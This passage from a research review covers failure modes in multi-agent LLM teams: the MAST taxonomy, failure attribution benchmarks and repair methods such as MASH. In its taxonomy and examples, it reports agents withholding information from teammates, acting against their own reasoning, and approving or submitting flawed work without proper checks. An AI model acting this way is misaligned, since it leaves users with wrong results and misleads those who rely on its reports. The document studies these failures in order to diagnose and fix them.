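The MAST researchers started with 150 traces from ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2 and two other systems: HyperAgent, which fixes bugs in existing software, and AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text.

The researchers used grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the material instead of setting them in advance. They gave each problem in a trace a short label, compared it with the labels from earlier traces, and merged or split labels as they went. They stopped when new traces showed no new kinds of failure. The method makes it harder for researchers to find only what they expect, but the list includes only failures that occurred in those five systems on those tasks.

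Three annotators then separately labelled the same five traces to check whether they applied the draft list in the same way. Agreement was weak at first, so they discussed their disagreements, rewrote definitions, and merged, split or dropped some of the modes before trying again with new traces. After these revisions, agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.88.

That is a high score, but it comes from a few traces and from people who had just agreed on what the definitions meant. An outsider with only the written list would probably agree with them less often. A high kappa also shows only that annotators can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) make this point about a later method in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*.

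The researchers used an LLM judge because reading all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long. They gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some worked examples, and its labels had a kappa of 0.77 with the human ones. The judge gave the same yes-or-no answer as people 94% of the time, but this overstates its accuracy because most modes are absent from most traces. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and about 83% of the failures it reported had also been marked by people. Kappa was similar, at 0.79, on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two frameworks that were not used to make the original list.

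The full dataset therefore probably misses nearly a quarter of the failures a person would have found. The judge may also miss some modes more often than others, so small differences in frequency between modes mean little.

### The 14 failure modes

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| *System design* | | *44.2%* |
| 1.1 Disobeys task specification | The agents break a requirement or limit in the request | 11.8% |
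| 1.2 Disobeys role specification | An agent steps outside its own job and acts like another agent | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo finished work | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| *Misalignment between agents* | | *32.3%* |
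| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fails to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that another agent needs | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
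| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes a different one | 13.2% |
| *Verification* | | *23.5%* |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The agents stop before they have finished | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | The agents check the work but miss what is wrong with it | 9.1% |

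These are shares of the failures that the judge labelled, not of runs. Suppose ten runs contain 20 labelled failures, and four of those are incorrect verification, each in a different run. Incorrect verification would then make up 20% of the failures but affect 40% of the runs. A run can also contain one of these failures and still succeed.

The shares also depend on the sample. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered about 200 tasks, system design made up 41.8% of the failures, misalignment 36.9% and verification 21.3%. The order of the three categories was the same in the later version, but the share for failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.7% to 6.8%.

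One mistake can also receive several labels, including one from each of the three categories. Suppose ChatDev leaves `sigma` out of the physics student's spring program, so the program does an ordinary fit instead of a weighted one. The program ignores part of the request, which counts as disobeying the task specification. If the chief technology officer knew about the uncertainties and didn't pass them on to the programmer, that is information withholding. If the reviewer compared the program with the request and approved it, that is incorrect verification.

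The name of the middle category is a little misleading. Its largest mode, reasoning–action mismatch, happens inside one agent, and an agent working alone can also drift off its task or restart a conversation. The three modes in the category that depend most on communication are failing to ask, withholding information and ignoring input. Together they make up 9.55% of the labelled failures. Including cases where agents step outside their roles brings the total to about 11%. Even this overstates the share of failures that require a team, since a lone agent can also fail to ask its user a question.

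Passing work between agents may still make each agent more likely to repeat a step or forget a requirement. To test this, researchers would have to label traces from a single agent on the same tasks and compare them with the teams' traces, but MAST's dataset contains only traces from teams.

### A word game, a chess game and a failed login

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word, which changes every day. The MAST researchers asked ChatDev for a standard version of the game, and ChatDev wrote a program that picked words from a short fixed list. The researchers then asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank. ChatDev's next program still used a fixed list and had some new errors.

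The researchers infer that the team misinterpreted its instructions, since a clearer request didn't help. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the request didn't say where a program with no word bank should get its words, such as from an online dictionary. A good programmer would have chosen a source or asked the user for one. ChatDev's agents can ask each other questions, but they can't ask the user.

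ChatDev failed in two ways when asked to build a chess game. The user wanted a two-player game with moves typed in ordinary chess notation, such as "Ke8" or "Qd4", but ChatDev produced one that expected pairs of board coordinates. The checking was also superficial. Although ChatDev has a code review and a system test, a chess program could pass because it compiled, even though it had bugs that appeared during play and had never been tested against the rules of chess.

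A rule like "bishops move diagonally" is easy to test in code, as the board agent in AutoGen's chess demonstration did.

The third example comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor agent directs other agents that each operate one app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username and find some contact details. The phone agent read the app's documentation and found that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. It never told the supervisor about the required format, and the supervisor never asked why the login had failed. After several more attempts, the task failed.

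Here the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. One knew the format and the other could have supplied the number, so together they had everything they needed. Working in a team creates this kind of failure. A single agent that had read the documentation would not have needed to pass the information on, though it might still have typed the wrong username. But such cases seem to be rare. Information withholding has the smallest share of the 14 failure modes, at 0.85%, whereas the faults in the Wordle and chess programs belong to much more common modes that could easily occur with a single agent.

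### How ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 differ

The MAST researchers also measured how often the teams succeeded on ProgramDev, a set of 30 requests for small, familiar programs such as tic-tac-toe and Sudoku. With GPT-4o, ChatDev succeeded on ten tasks (33.3%) and MetaGPT on twelve (40%), a difference too small to say which team is better. Both rates are low for programs with plenty of published examples to imitate.

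HyperAgent succeeded on 25.3% of its tasks, which involved repairing bugs in large existing projects from SWE-bench Lite. That is much harder than writing tic-tac-toe, so the score doesn't make HyperAgent a worse team than the other two. A ranking across benchmarks would mostly reflect task difficulty, and partly the choice of base model.

The MAST researchers also compared the failures of ChatDev and MetaGPT on a larger set of 100 programming tasks, again with GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and in coordination between agents, but it had more in verification, with 77 to ChatDev's 30. These figures count failure labels, and one program can receive up to three for verification, so MetaGPT's 77 may come from fewer than 77 programs.

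Both results fit the designs. MetaGPT's documents leave its agents much less room to stray from the task or repeat work than ChatDev's conversations do. But ChatDev has a separate reviewer and tester, while MetaGPT's Engineer tests its own code.

Part of the difference may be due to conversation length, because a longer conversation gives the judge more text in which to find a repeated step or a change of subject. Fewer labelled failures also do not necessarily mean better software, since ChatDev did far better than MetaGPT in *E2EDev*.

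AG2's profile is hard to compare with either, because its traces come mainly from mathematics problems. In one trace, an agent failed to recognize that it should stop. The assistant correctly pointed out that the problem didn't contain enough information to solve it. The other agent replied with a stock message telling it to keep solving the problem, so the assistant explained again that it couldn't, and received the same message. AutoGen's automatic replies create this risk. The developer had written a stopping condition for a finished answer but not for a problem that couldn't be solved.

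### Which faults ruin a run?

A common fault isn't necessarily harmful. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark of IT problems. In the part they used, a single agent investigates a malfunction in a computer system, using tools to search logs and measurements. The results therefore don't cover coordination between agents, but they can be used to compare successful and failed runs.

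Step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST's own dataset, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. Repeating a measurement can be sensible in this kind of work because it shows whether the system is recovering. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, which suggests that it sometimes gave up too early, so preventing repetition could make this agent worse.

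Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. The agent often found the right signals but stopped before confirming what they meant. In Kimi-K2's failed runs, the faults that stood out were stopping too early and failing to recognize when to stop.

Sebin and colleagues use such comparisons to divide the modes into fatal and recoverable ones, but inconsistently. They first call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw, then list it among the recoverable ones. Reasoning–action mismatch also appears in both groups. The division is difficult partly because the comparison can't separate causes from symptoms. An agent that has misunderstood the problem is likely to search for longer, so it has more chances to repeat itself or lose track.

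If an agent submits a wrong answer, either it didn't check the answer or its check missed the error. A wrong submission therefore almost always involves a verification failure, whatever the original mistake was. In the spring program, the original mistake was to ignore the third column, and the reviewer didn't catch it, so either a better programmer or a better reviewer would have helped.

### Failures missing from the list

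MAST mainly lists process failures and has no mode for an agent that follows the process well but gets the science wrong. Ni and Buehler's copper plate team, for instance, worked quite sensibly but used the wrong equation. A MAST judge could label the critic's approval as incorrect verification, but no label covers the choice of equation.

*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal behaviour in agent teams, had to add two families of failure modes to MAST because of this gap. It uses error codes to sort failed actions into MAST's modes automatically. One of the added families covers a single agent's abilities, including errors in arithmetic or logic and a tendency to follow misleading information. The other covers errors that an agent inherits from an earlier step. Without it, one early mistake could look like several independent failures.

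The gap looks larger in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which lists 65 types of failure. It draws its examples from published research and from GitHub, where developers report problems with building, connecting and maintaining these systems. In its mapping, 63% of the failures from GitHub and 67% of those from the literature belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. All 14 MAST modes match at least one type on this list, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

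Those percentages are rough. When the researchers inspected 50 GitHub failures one at a time, they judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, while the mapping gave 33 for the same 50. The two methods agreed on 36 cases. That is 72%, but with so many failures falling outside MAST on either count, chance alone would produce agreement on 59%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.59}{1 - 0.59} \approx 0.32$$

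So it is hard to say exactly which failures MAST covers. But the comparison shows that a list made from conversation traces misses many problems that developers meet elsewhere, such as a failed package installation, which prevents any conversation from taking place.

Other gaps appear when the agents represent different people or organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with such teams, in which each agent also has private information. An agent can then fail by sharing what it should withhold. For example, an agent negotiating for a buyer shouldn't reveal the buyer's highest price. The paper also argues that three MAST failure modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) don't arise when every agent keeps its own context. These modes account for 20.7% of the failures in MAST's dataset. The argument seems too strong for step repetition,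 at least, since the lone agent in ITBench repeated itself constantly.

Several of the MAST researchers now think that a fixed list can't be enough. Cemri and colleagues developed AdaMAST, which generates a list of failures for a single system from that system's traces. An entry can describe a programming agent that uses a greedy strategy (taking the best-looking option at each step) on a problem that needs dynamic programming (combining the solutions of smaller problems), or a science agent whose derivation is numerically consistent but violates a physical law. The second example is much closer to the copper plate case than anything in MAST.

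They produced lists for six domains and measured how much each pair had in common with the Jaccard index, the number of shared entries divided by the number of different entries in the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average score was 0.14, which two lists of 20 entries would get if they had only five in common. Some of the difference may come from wording, because a language model writes a new list for each domain and may describe the same fault in two ways. The original list is still useful. When Cemri and colleagues gave a coding agent feedback as it worked, it solved 68% of 50 benchmark tasks with feedback based on MAST's modes and 70% with feedback based on a list made for that agent, a difference of one task.

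### Would better base models be enough?

The MAST researchers conjecture that better base models alone won't remove all the failures on their list. Some would probably remain, because newer models still fail in several of the same ways. But a better model can remove a large share of the failures without any change to the team, so MAST's figures from 2025 are a poor guide to how a team would fail today.

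Their argument starts from human organisations, in which capable people can fail together if the organisation is badly designed. They also have evidence that design matters. ChatDev and MetaGPT ran on the same model and attempted the same tasks, yet had very different failures. Small changes to ChatDev's instructions and structure also raised its success rate with the model unchanged. This evidence doesn't show how much a better model would help, because a failure can have more than one remedy. A clearer instruction might stop an agent from ignoring a requirement, but so might a model that follows instructions more reliably.

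The main objection is that the data is old, with traces from models released between 2023 and early 2025, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the small open model CodeLlama. Some of the most common faults, such as repeating finished steps or reasoning towards one action and taking another, seem to be weaknesses of those models as much as of the teams.

The ITBench traces give some support to this objection, since all three models worked in the same kind of agent:

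| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Traces with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Gemini, the strongest model, had about half as many kinds of fault in each failed run as the weakest, and it never lost its conversation history. Its actions failed to match its reasoning in 31% of traces, compared with over 90% for the other two models. Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated, often a single bad check at the end, whereas GPT-OSS-120B tended to make a small error early and build on it until the whole investigation went wrong.

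Three models are too few to establish a general law, and they differ in more than ability. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if, as models improve, the clumsier faults disappear first and the failure to recognise a wrong answer disappears last. Hamdi and colleagues found much the same weakness in single agents that used newer models to write simulation code.

#### Magentic-One with newer models

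The best recent evidence about a real team comes from *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), which tested Magentic-One, the AutoGen-based team with an Orchestrator, using two models from the same family. Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason briefly, solved 18% of the SWE-bench tasks used, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, solved 62%. Together, the stronger model and the extra reasoning removed more than half of the failures. Success also rose from 21.3% to 51.3% on command-line tasks and from 72.5% to 98.3% in simulated customer service.

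They then left Flash in charge of the work and let it receive advice from Pro at certain moments. In one arrangement, the Orchestrator decided when to ask. In others, the advice came at random moments or according to fixed rules, such as at the start, at the end and whenever progress stalled. In the last, a small program called ARIA decided, having learned from earlier runs when advice tended to pay off. An LLM judge gave each failed run one main failure mode from MAST's list. These are the results on SWE-bench, with the last two columns showing shares of the failed runs:

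| When Flash received advice | Tasks solved | Verification was the main failure | Ignored input was the main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 86% | not reported |
| When the Orchestrator asked | 29.3% | 83% | 0% |
| At random moments | 28.0% | 68% | 16% |
| By fixed rules | 41.3% | 46% | 47% |
| When ARIA decided | 48.0% | 34% | 58% |

The 86% in the first row isn't directly comparable with the 23.5% in MAST's dataset, because MAST counts every labelled failure, while this judge chose one main failure for each run. Its list of labels also had no entry for a plain error of reasoning. If Flash misunderstood a bug and submitted a patch that didn't fix it, "verification" may have been the closest label available. The figure is therefore good evidence that Flash submitted a lot of wrong patches without noticing, but weaker evidence that poor checking was the original problem.

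With ARIA's better-timed advice, verification was the main failure in 26 failed runs, compared with 70 when the advice came at random moments. But the number of runs that failed mainly because Flash ignored the advice rose from about 16 to about 45, based on the published shares, and overtook the number with verification failures. Flash was most likely to ignore advice given just before the final submission.

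The Orchestrator asked for advice less than once in every two tasks, and usually late, so it had little advice to ignore. Its score of 0% for ignored input therefore isn't a sign of good teamwork.

Across all the experiments, ignored input made up 17.3% of the failures, compared with 1.9% in MAST's dataset. Sowietzki and colleagues had added a source of advice that the team could ignore, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are worse at using input. They conclude that a failure profile belongs to the whole system and not to its models alone, which supports the part of the MAST researchers' conjecture about design.

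Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the advice and assigned the labels, so the labels may well be biased towards finding that its suggestions deserved more attention. People checked a sample and confirmed that Flash had received relevant advice and hadn't acted on it, so the fault is real, though its exact share is less certain.

Teams with the same success rate can fail in different runs and for different reasons. ARIA and the fixed rules both solved 34.7% of the command-line tasks, yet each succeeded in 12 runs where the other failed. Verification was the main failure in 53% of ARIA's failed runs and in 82% of those under the fixed rules.

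## Can the cause of a failure be found and repaired?

On the main benchmark, automatic methods can now identify the responsible agent in about two-thirds of failed runs, but they find the exact step in fewer than half. Several groups have made teams more reliable by changing their instructions or structure, though few have tested these repairs on tasks not used to design them.

MAST's 14 failure modes classify what went wrong in a run, but a developer who wants to fix the team also needs to know which agent and which step caused the failure. Identifying them from the run's trace is called failure attribution.

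### What counts as the cause?

A trace often contains several mistakes, and many of them do no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, single out the important one with a counterfactual test: would the run have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that step? Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after correcting agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if correcting it turns a failure into a success:

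$$Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1$$

If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a team works on the physics student's spring measurements:

1. The planner tells the coder to fit a line to the loads and extensions, but leaves out the student's remark about uncertainties.
2. The coder, who sees only these instructions, writes an ordinary fit.
3. The executor runs the program, which prints a slope of 3.5.
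4. The reviewer, who has the student's full request, approves the program.
5. The coder reports a slope of 3.5.

The error becomes visible at step 5, because the weighted slope is 2.02, but the coder is correctly repeating the program's output there. The mistakes are at steps 1 and 4. If the planner had mentioned the uncertainties at step 1, the coder would probably have used them, and if the reviewer had noticed at step 4 that they were missing, the coder could have corrected the program. Both mistakes pass the test, so the earliest-error rule attributes the failure to the planner.

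A different rule would blame the reviewer. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a mistake isn't decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. Under this rule, step 4 decided the failure, because the run was recoverable until the reviewer approved the program. Either answer could help a developer, who might improve the planner's instructions or the reviewer's. But the two rules can give different "correct" answers for the same trace, so scores on benchmarks that use different rules aren't directly comparable.

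### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams. CaptainAgent, a method in the AG2 library that assembles a team for each question, produced 126 of the teams. The other team, Magentic-One, accounts for 58 of the failures. All the runs are attempts at questions from GAIA or AssistantBench, which often require searching the web. CaptainAgent's traces average about 9 steps and Magentic-One's about 52.

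Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, partly because they sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agents to check whether the information was there. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having language models identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. A model read the whole trace at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

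Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. In the spring example, a method that blamed the coder's final report instead of the coder's program would have the same agent accuracy. Knowing the right agent but not the right step may be of little use to a developer, since Magentic-One's Orchestrator, for example, can act dozens of times in one run.

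### Tracing an error back to its source

Most later methods try to separate causes from symptoms. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a web search in which an agent reports "no results found". The cause may be an earlier agent that wrote too narrow a query, even though the agent reporting the failure looks responsible. Their method works backwards along the flow of information, estimating each agent's importance to the team and how much the outcome would improve if that agent had performed normally. It found the right step in up to 36.2% of cases.

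Ma and colleagues also report that acting on these diagnoses raised task success by an average of 22.4%. But they validated the suggested changes with counterfactual simulations, which provide weaker evidence than running the repaired teams on new tasks would.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for causes, in two stages. A language model first marks suspicious steps and draws a graph of how they depend on one another. It adds an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to pick a step that likely caused the failure.

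The second stage examines the steps around that culprit. The model writes a corrected version $\hat{\tau}_k$ of every step, then considers a mixed trace in which only the first $i$ steps are corrected:

$$\hat{\tau}_1, \ldots, \hat{\tau}_i, \tau_{i+1}, \ldots, \tau_n$$

The method predicts the outcome of the trace and compares the prediction with the right answer. If correcting one more step makes the predicted outcome much better, that step is a likely cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.27% in step accuracy over earlier methods on Who&When.

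The mixed trace is an imperfect substitute for a real rerun. In the spring example, it corrects the planner's instructions but keeps the coder's ordinary fit, so the result is still 3.5. Taken literally, this would mean the planner did not cause the failure. The method works only if the model predicts how the coder would have responded to the corrected instructions.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add a separate search for loops. A graph of information flow can miss a loop because agents that keep repeating an unsuccessful action may not be passing a false statement from one to the next. The method looks for the earliest step that started or sustained the loop. Its step accuracy was higher than the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One traces and 4.40 on the CaptainAgent traces.

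### How accurate is attribution now?

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods under a common setup and compared them with its own. Its method works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers, names or phrases that recur in different steps. It gives the model those steps in detail, replaces repeated passages with references, and adds a short overview of the whole run. The model answers in a single call.

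These are some of the results on Who&When with two 2026 models:

| Method | Step accuracy, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Step accuracy, GLM-5.3-Flash | Tokens per trace, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17.4% | 9.8% | 8,200 |
| A2P (one call with guided causal reasoning) | 37.5% | 40.8% | 8,400 |
| DCFA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 141,200 |
| CORRECT (uses patterns from past errors) | 41.3% | 44.6% | 20,600 |
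| CoLFA | 44.6% | 46.7% | 7,100 |

CoLFA had the best overall step accuracy in the comparison, 46.7%, though the comparison doesn't include the method from Liao and colleagues. CoLFA identified the correct step in 86 of the 184 failures, only four more than CORRECT. The best agent accuracy was 69.6%, from CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

DCFA did no better than A2P in this test, despite using up to 17 times as many tokens. Luo and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves, so the original developers might have got better results. Still, a well-organised prompt seems to provide much of the benefit of a more elaborate causal analysis. Giving the model more text can even reduce accuracy, which fell from 46.7% to 39.1% with GLM when Luo and colleagues included the full text of every step.

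The methods also had the correct answer to each question, which a developer may have during testing but a user normally doesn't. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 traces averaging 156 steps, the models did not have the answers. CoLFA again did best, but it found the exact step in only 23.6% of cases, and its guesses were off by an average of 35 steps.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, 63.3% for the step and 81.0% for the agent, using a model trained specifically for attribution. These results come from another benchmark, TracerTraj, so they don't show that the model would beat CoLFA on Who&When. On TracerTraj, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7% of the steps without special training.

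### What a complete record adds

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In the spring example, a reader who couldn't see the coder's input wouldn't know whether the planner had left out the uncertainties or the coder had ignored them. Chen and colleagues judge that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from the recorded outputs. Some of the benchmark's official answers may therefore be educated guesses.

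Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose internal components take the place of team members. Each record includes the agents' inputs, outputs, tool results and configuration, along with software for running the system again. Chen and colleagues tested an attribution agent that could search these records, and hid parts of them to see what mattered:

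| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Complete record, plus the ability to rerun | 67% | 33% |

Seeing the inputs helped far more than rerunning the system. This is useful because developers can easily save every input, while restoring a web browser or a database to its earlier state can be hard.

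Even with complete records, people don't always agree on the cause. The annotators' first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.72 for which agent caused the failure and 0.64 for which step did. Some of a method's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable alternative answers.

### Mistakes in successful runs

A mistake found in a failed trace may not have caused the failure. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied local errors that don't decide the outcome on their own, which they call implicit failures. These errors are "implicit" because the final result doesn't reveal them, but they can be easy to see in the trace, as when a program tries to read an audio file as text.

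Among 1,828 traces, mostly from web research and mathematics, 54.3% of the successful runs contained at least one such error, compared with 75.2% of the failed ones. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and found another route in 14.3%. An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%. Another agent of equal rank repaired only 1.4%, which is discouraging if teammates are meant to catch one another's errors. A language model applied these labels, and human checks found that it had missed some errors.

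Huang and colleagues then ran a direct version of the counterfactual test. They restored a run to the point of an error, replaced the faulty step with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let the team continue. As a control, they restarted from the same point with the original step unchanged. The table shows how often a run that had failed now succeeded:

| Team and task | Step unchanged | Step corrected |
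|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| AG2, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, general knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| AG2, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| AG2, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The control is essential because 42% of the failed runs on school mathematics succeeded without any correction, when the agents continued differently the second time. A developer who changed one step and saw the run succeed might have credited the change for a success that could have happened by chance. The gains in the first four rows are clearly larger than chance would produce, but those in the last three are not.

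The large gains are puzzling, though, because these errors weren't supposed to decide the outcome. If correcting one rescues nearly half of MetaGPT's failed runs, many of these errors were decisive by the counterfactual test. Gemini may also have provided more than a local correction, since it is stronger than the models that ran the teams, and on a general-knowledge question a better-written step could contain most of the answer. Having Gemini rewrite an error-free step would have helped to separate these explanations. The corrections also carried a small risk, since 8.3% of MetaGPT's successful runs failed after one, compared with 2.0% when the step was unchanged.

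Each replay repairs one past run. To do better on the next task, a developer has to change the team itself.

### Repairing ChatDev and AG2 by hand

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes two such experiments in an appendix. For ChatDev, the researchers first rewrote the role prompts. Junior agents had been ending discussions too early, so the researchers allowed only the senior agent in a conversation to finish it. They also told the checking agents to consider unusual cases. In a second version, they changed the chain into a loop. Work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agreed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or until the team reached a maximum number of rounds.

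| Version of ChatDev | Small programs (32 tasks) | HumanEval | Labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 correct (25.0%) | 89.6% | 1,080 |
| Better role prompts | 11 correct (34.4%) | 90.3% | 951 |
| Review loop | 13 correct (40.6%) | 91.5% | 900 |

Scores rose with both changes, but the evidence that the changes help is weak. Even if the review loop kept all eight of the original successes and added five, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 16. On HumanEval, the improvement was only three problems out of 164. More than half of the small programs still failed after either repair.

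These programs also resemble the ones whose failures led to the changes, so they are a weak test of whether the repairs work on other tasks. HumanEval is a more independent test, but ChatDev already solved nearly 90% of it, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers tested two repairs to AG2 on 200 school mathematics problems. One gave the original pair of agents a clearer prompt with a section on verification. The other replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

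| Version of AG2 | Accuracy, GPT-4 | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 1,622 |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% | 1,818 |
| New topology | 85.50% | 88.83% | 462 |

The new topology produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o ($p = 0.03$) but not with GPT-4 ($p = 0.4$). On these problems, the better prompt did at least as well with both models and was much simpler to introduce.

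Summed across the categories in the paper's chart, AG2's labelled failures rose by 12% with the better prompt and fell by 72% with the new topology, although the text states that both changes reduced failures. Yet the better prompt had the higher accuracy. As with ChatDev and MetaGPT, conversation length may explain part of the difference in labels. Developers should therefore choose a repair by whether more tasks succeed, and use failure labels mainly for ideas about what to try.

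### Tuning agents, links and the whole team

*Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MASH, a system that automates this kind of repair. A harness is the set of rules and software around the models that controls their tools, their messages and when they act. MASH changes these rules for single agents (nodes), the links between them (edges) and the coordination of the whole team (the graph). It keeps the models, the basic roles and the topology fixed.

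Suppose one agent finds a company's revenue but leaves out the year, a second agent passes the figure on, and a third compares it with revenue from a different year. Diagnosing each step separately would produce three problems and three overlapping repairs. MASH traces all three problems to the missing year. It might then require the first agent to state the year, require the handoff to include it, and stop the team from comparing figures until the years match.

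GPT-5.4 diagnoses the failures and proposes up to three changes per round. MASH first rejects changes that are invalid or don't match their description. It tests the rest on a few of the tasks used for diagnosis, then on a larger set of separate tasks. It applies at most one change to the harness per round, and only if that change raised the score enough at both stages. After up to 20 rounds, the researchers froze the harness and measured its performance on test tasks.

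The team in the main experiment had a central coordinator and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. Scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | Original team | Best rival method | MASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 40.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (difficult searches) | 20.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| Plancraft (planning in Minecraft) | 53.0 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 35.0 | 43.6 | 48.2 |

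Of the repairs described here, these have the strongest evidence of working on new tasks, because the researchers stopped changing the rules before the final test. The gains of 8 to 13 points are also large compared with the variation between repeated optimisation runs. But the test tasks came from the same four benchmarks, so the results don't show that rules learned from financial research would help with, say, simulation code.

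Compared with Meta-Harness, an earlier automatic method, MASH left 25.5% fewer failures in the links between agents and 29.1% fewer in team coordination, but only 7.7% fewer within single agents. Better rules can make an agent include the year when it sends a revenue figure to another agent, but they probably help less when an agent can't work out which figure it needs.

MASH tests each proposed change and discards the ones that don't help, so it can work with an imperfect diagnosis. When Lin and colleagues replaced its structured diagnosis with a free-form one, the Finance-Agent score fell only from 52.0 to 50.3. When they also removed changes that span several levels, the score was still 48.3, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the original team came from the basic cycle of proposing and testing changes. This may be why automatic repair can work even though attribution methods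 usually miss the exact step that caused the failure.

Each Finance-Agent optimisation can take up to 4,000 task attempts, but a developer may be able to reuse the result. Rules tuned for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also improved teams using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 without further changes. All three are small models, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the same rules help teams using the strongest models of late 2026.

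## Does a team beat a single agent given the same resources?

A team usually does not beat a single agent given the same resources if every agent has the same information. A single model that answers several times and takes a vote tends to do as well as a team that discusses the question, and often costs less to run. Teams have beaten single agents by wide margins on financial research and broad web searches, where agents can work on separate parts of the task, but those teams probably used several times as many tokens. Only a small part of the evidence concerns software, and almost none of it concerns MetaGPT, ChatDev or AutoGen.

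### Separating computation from coordination

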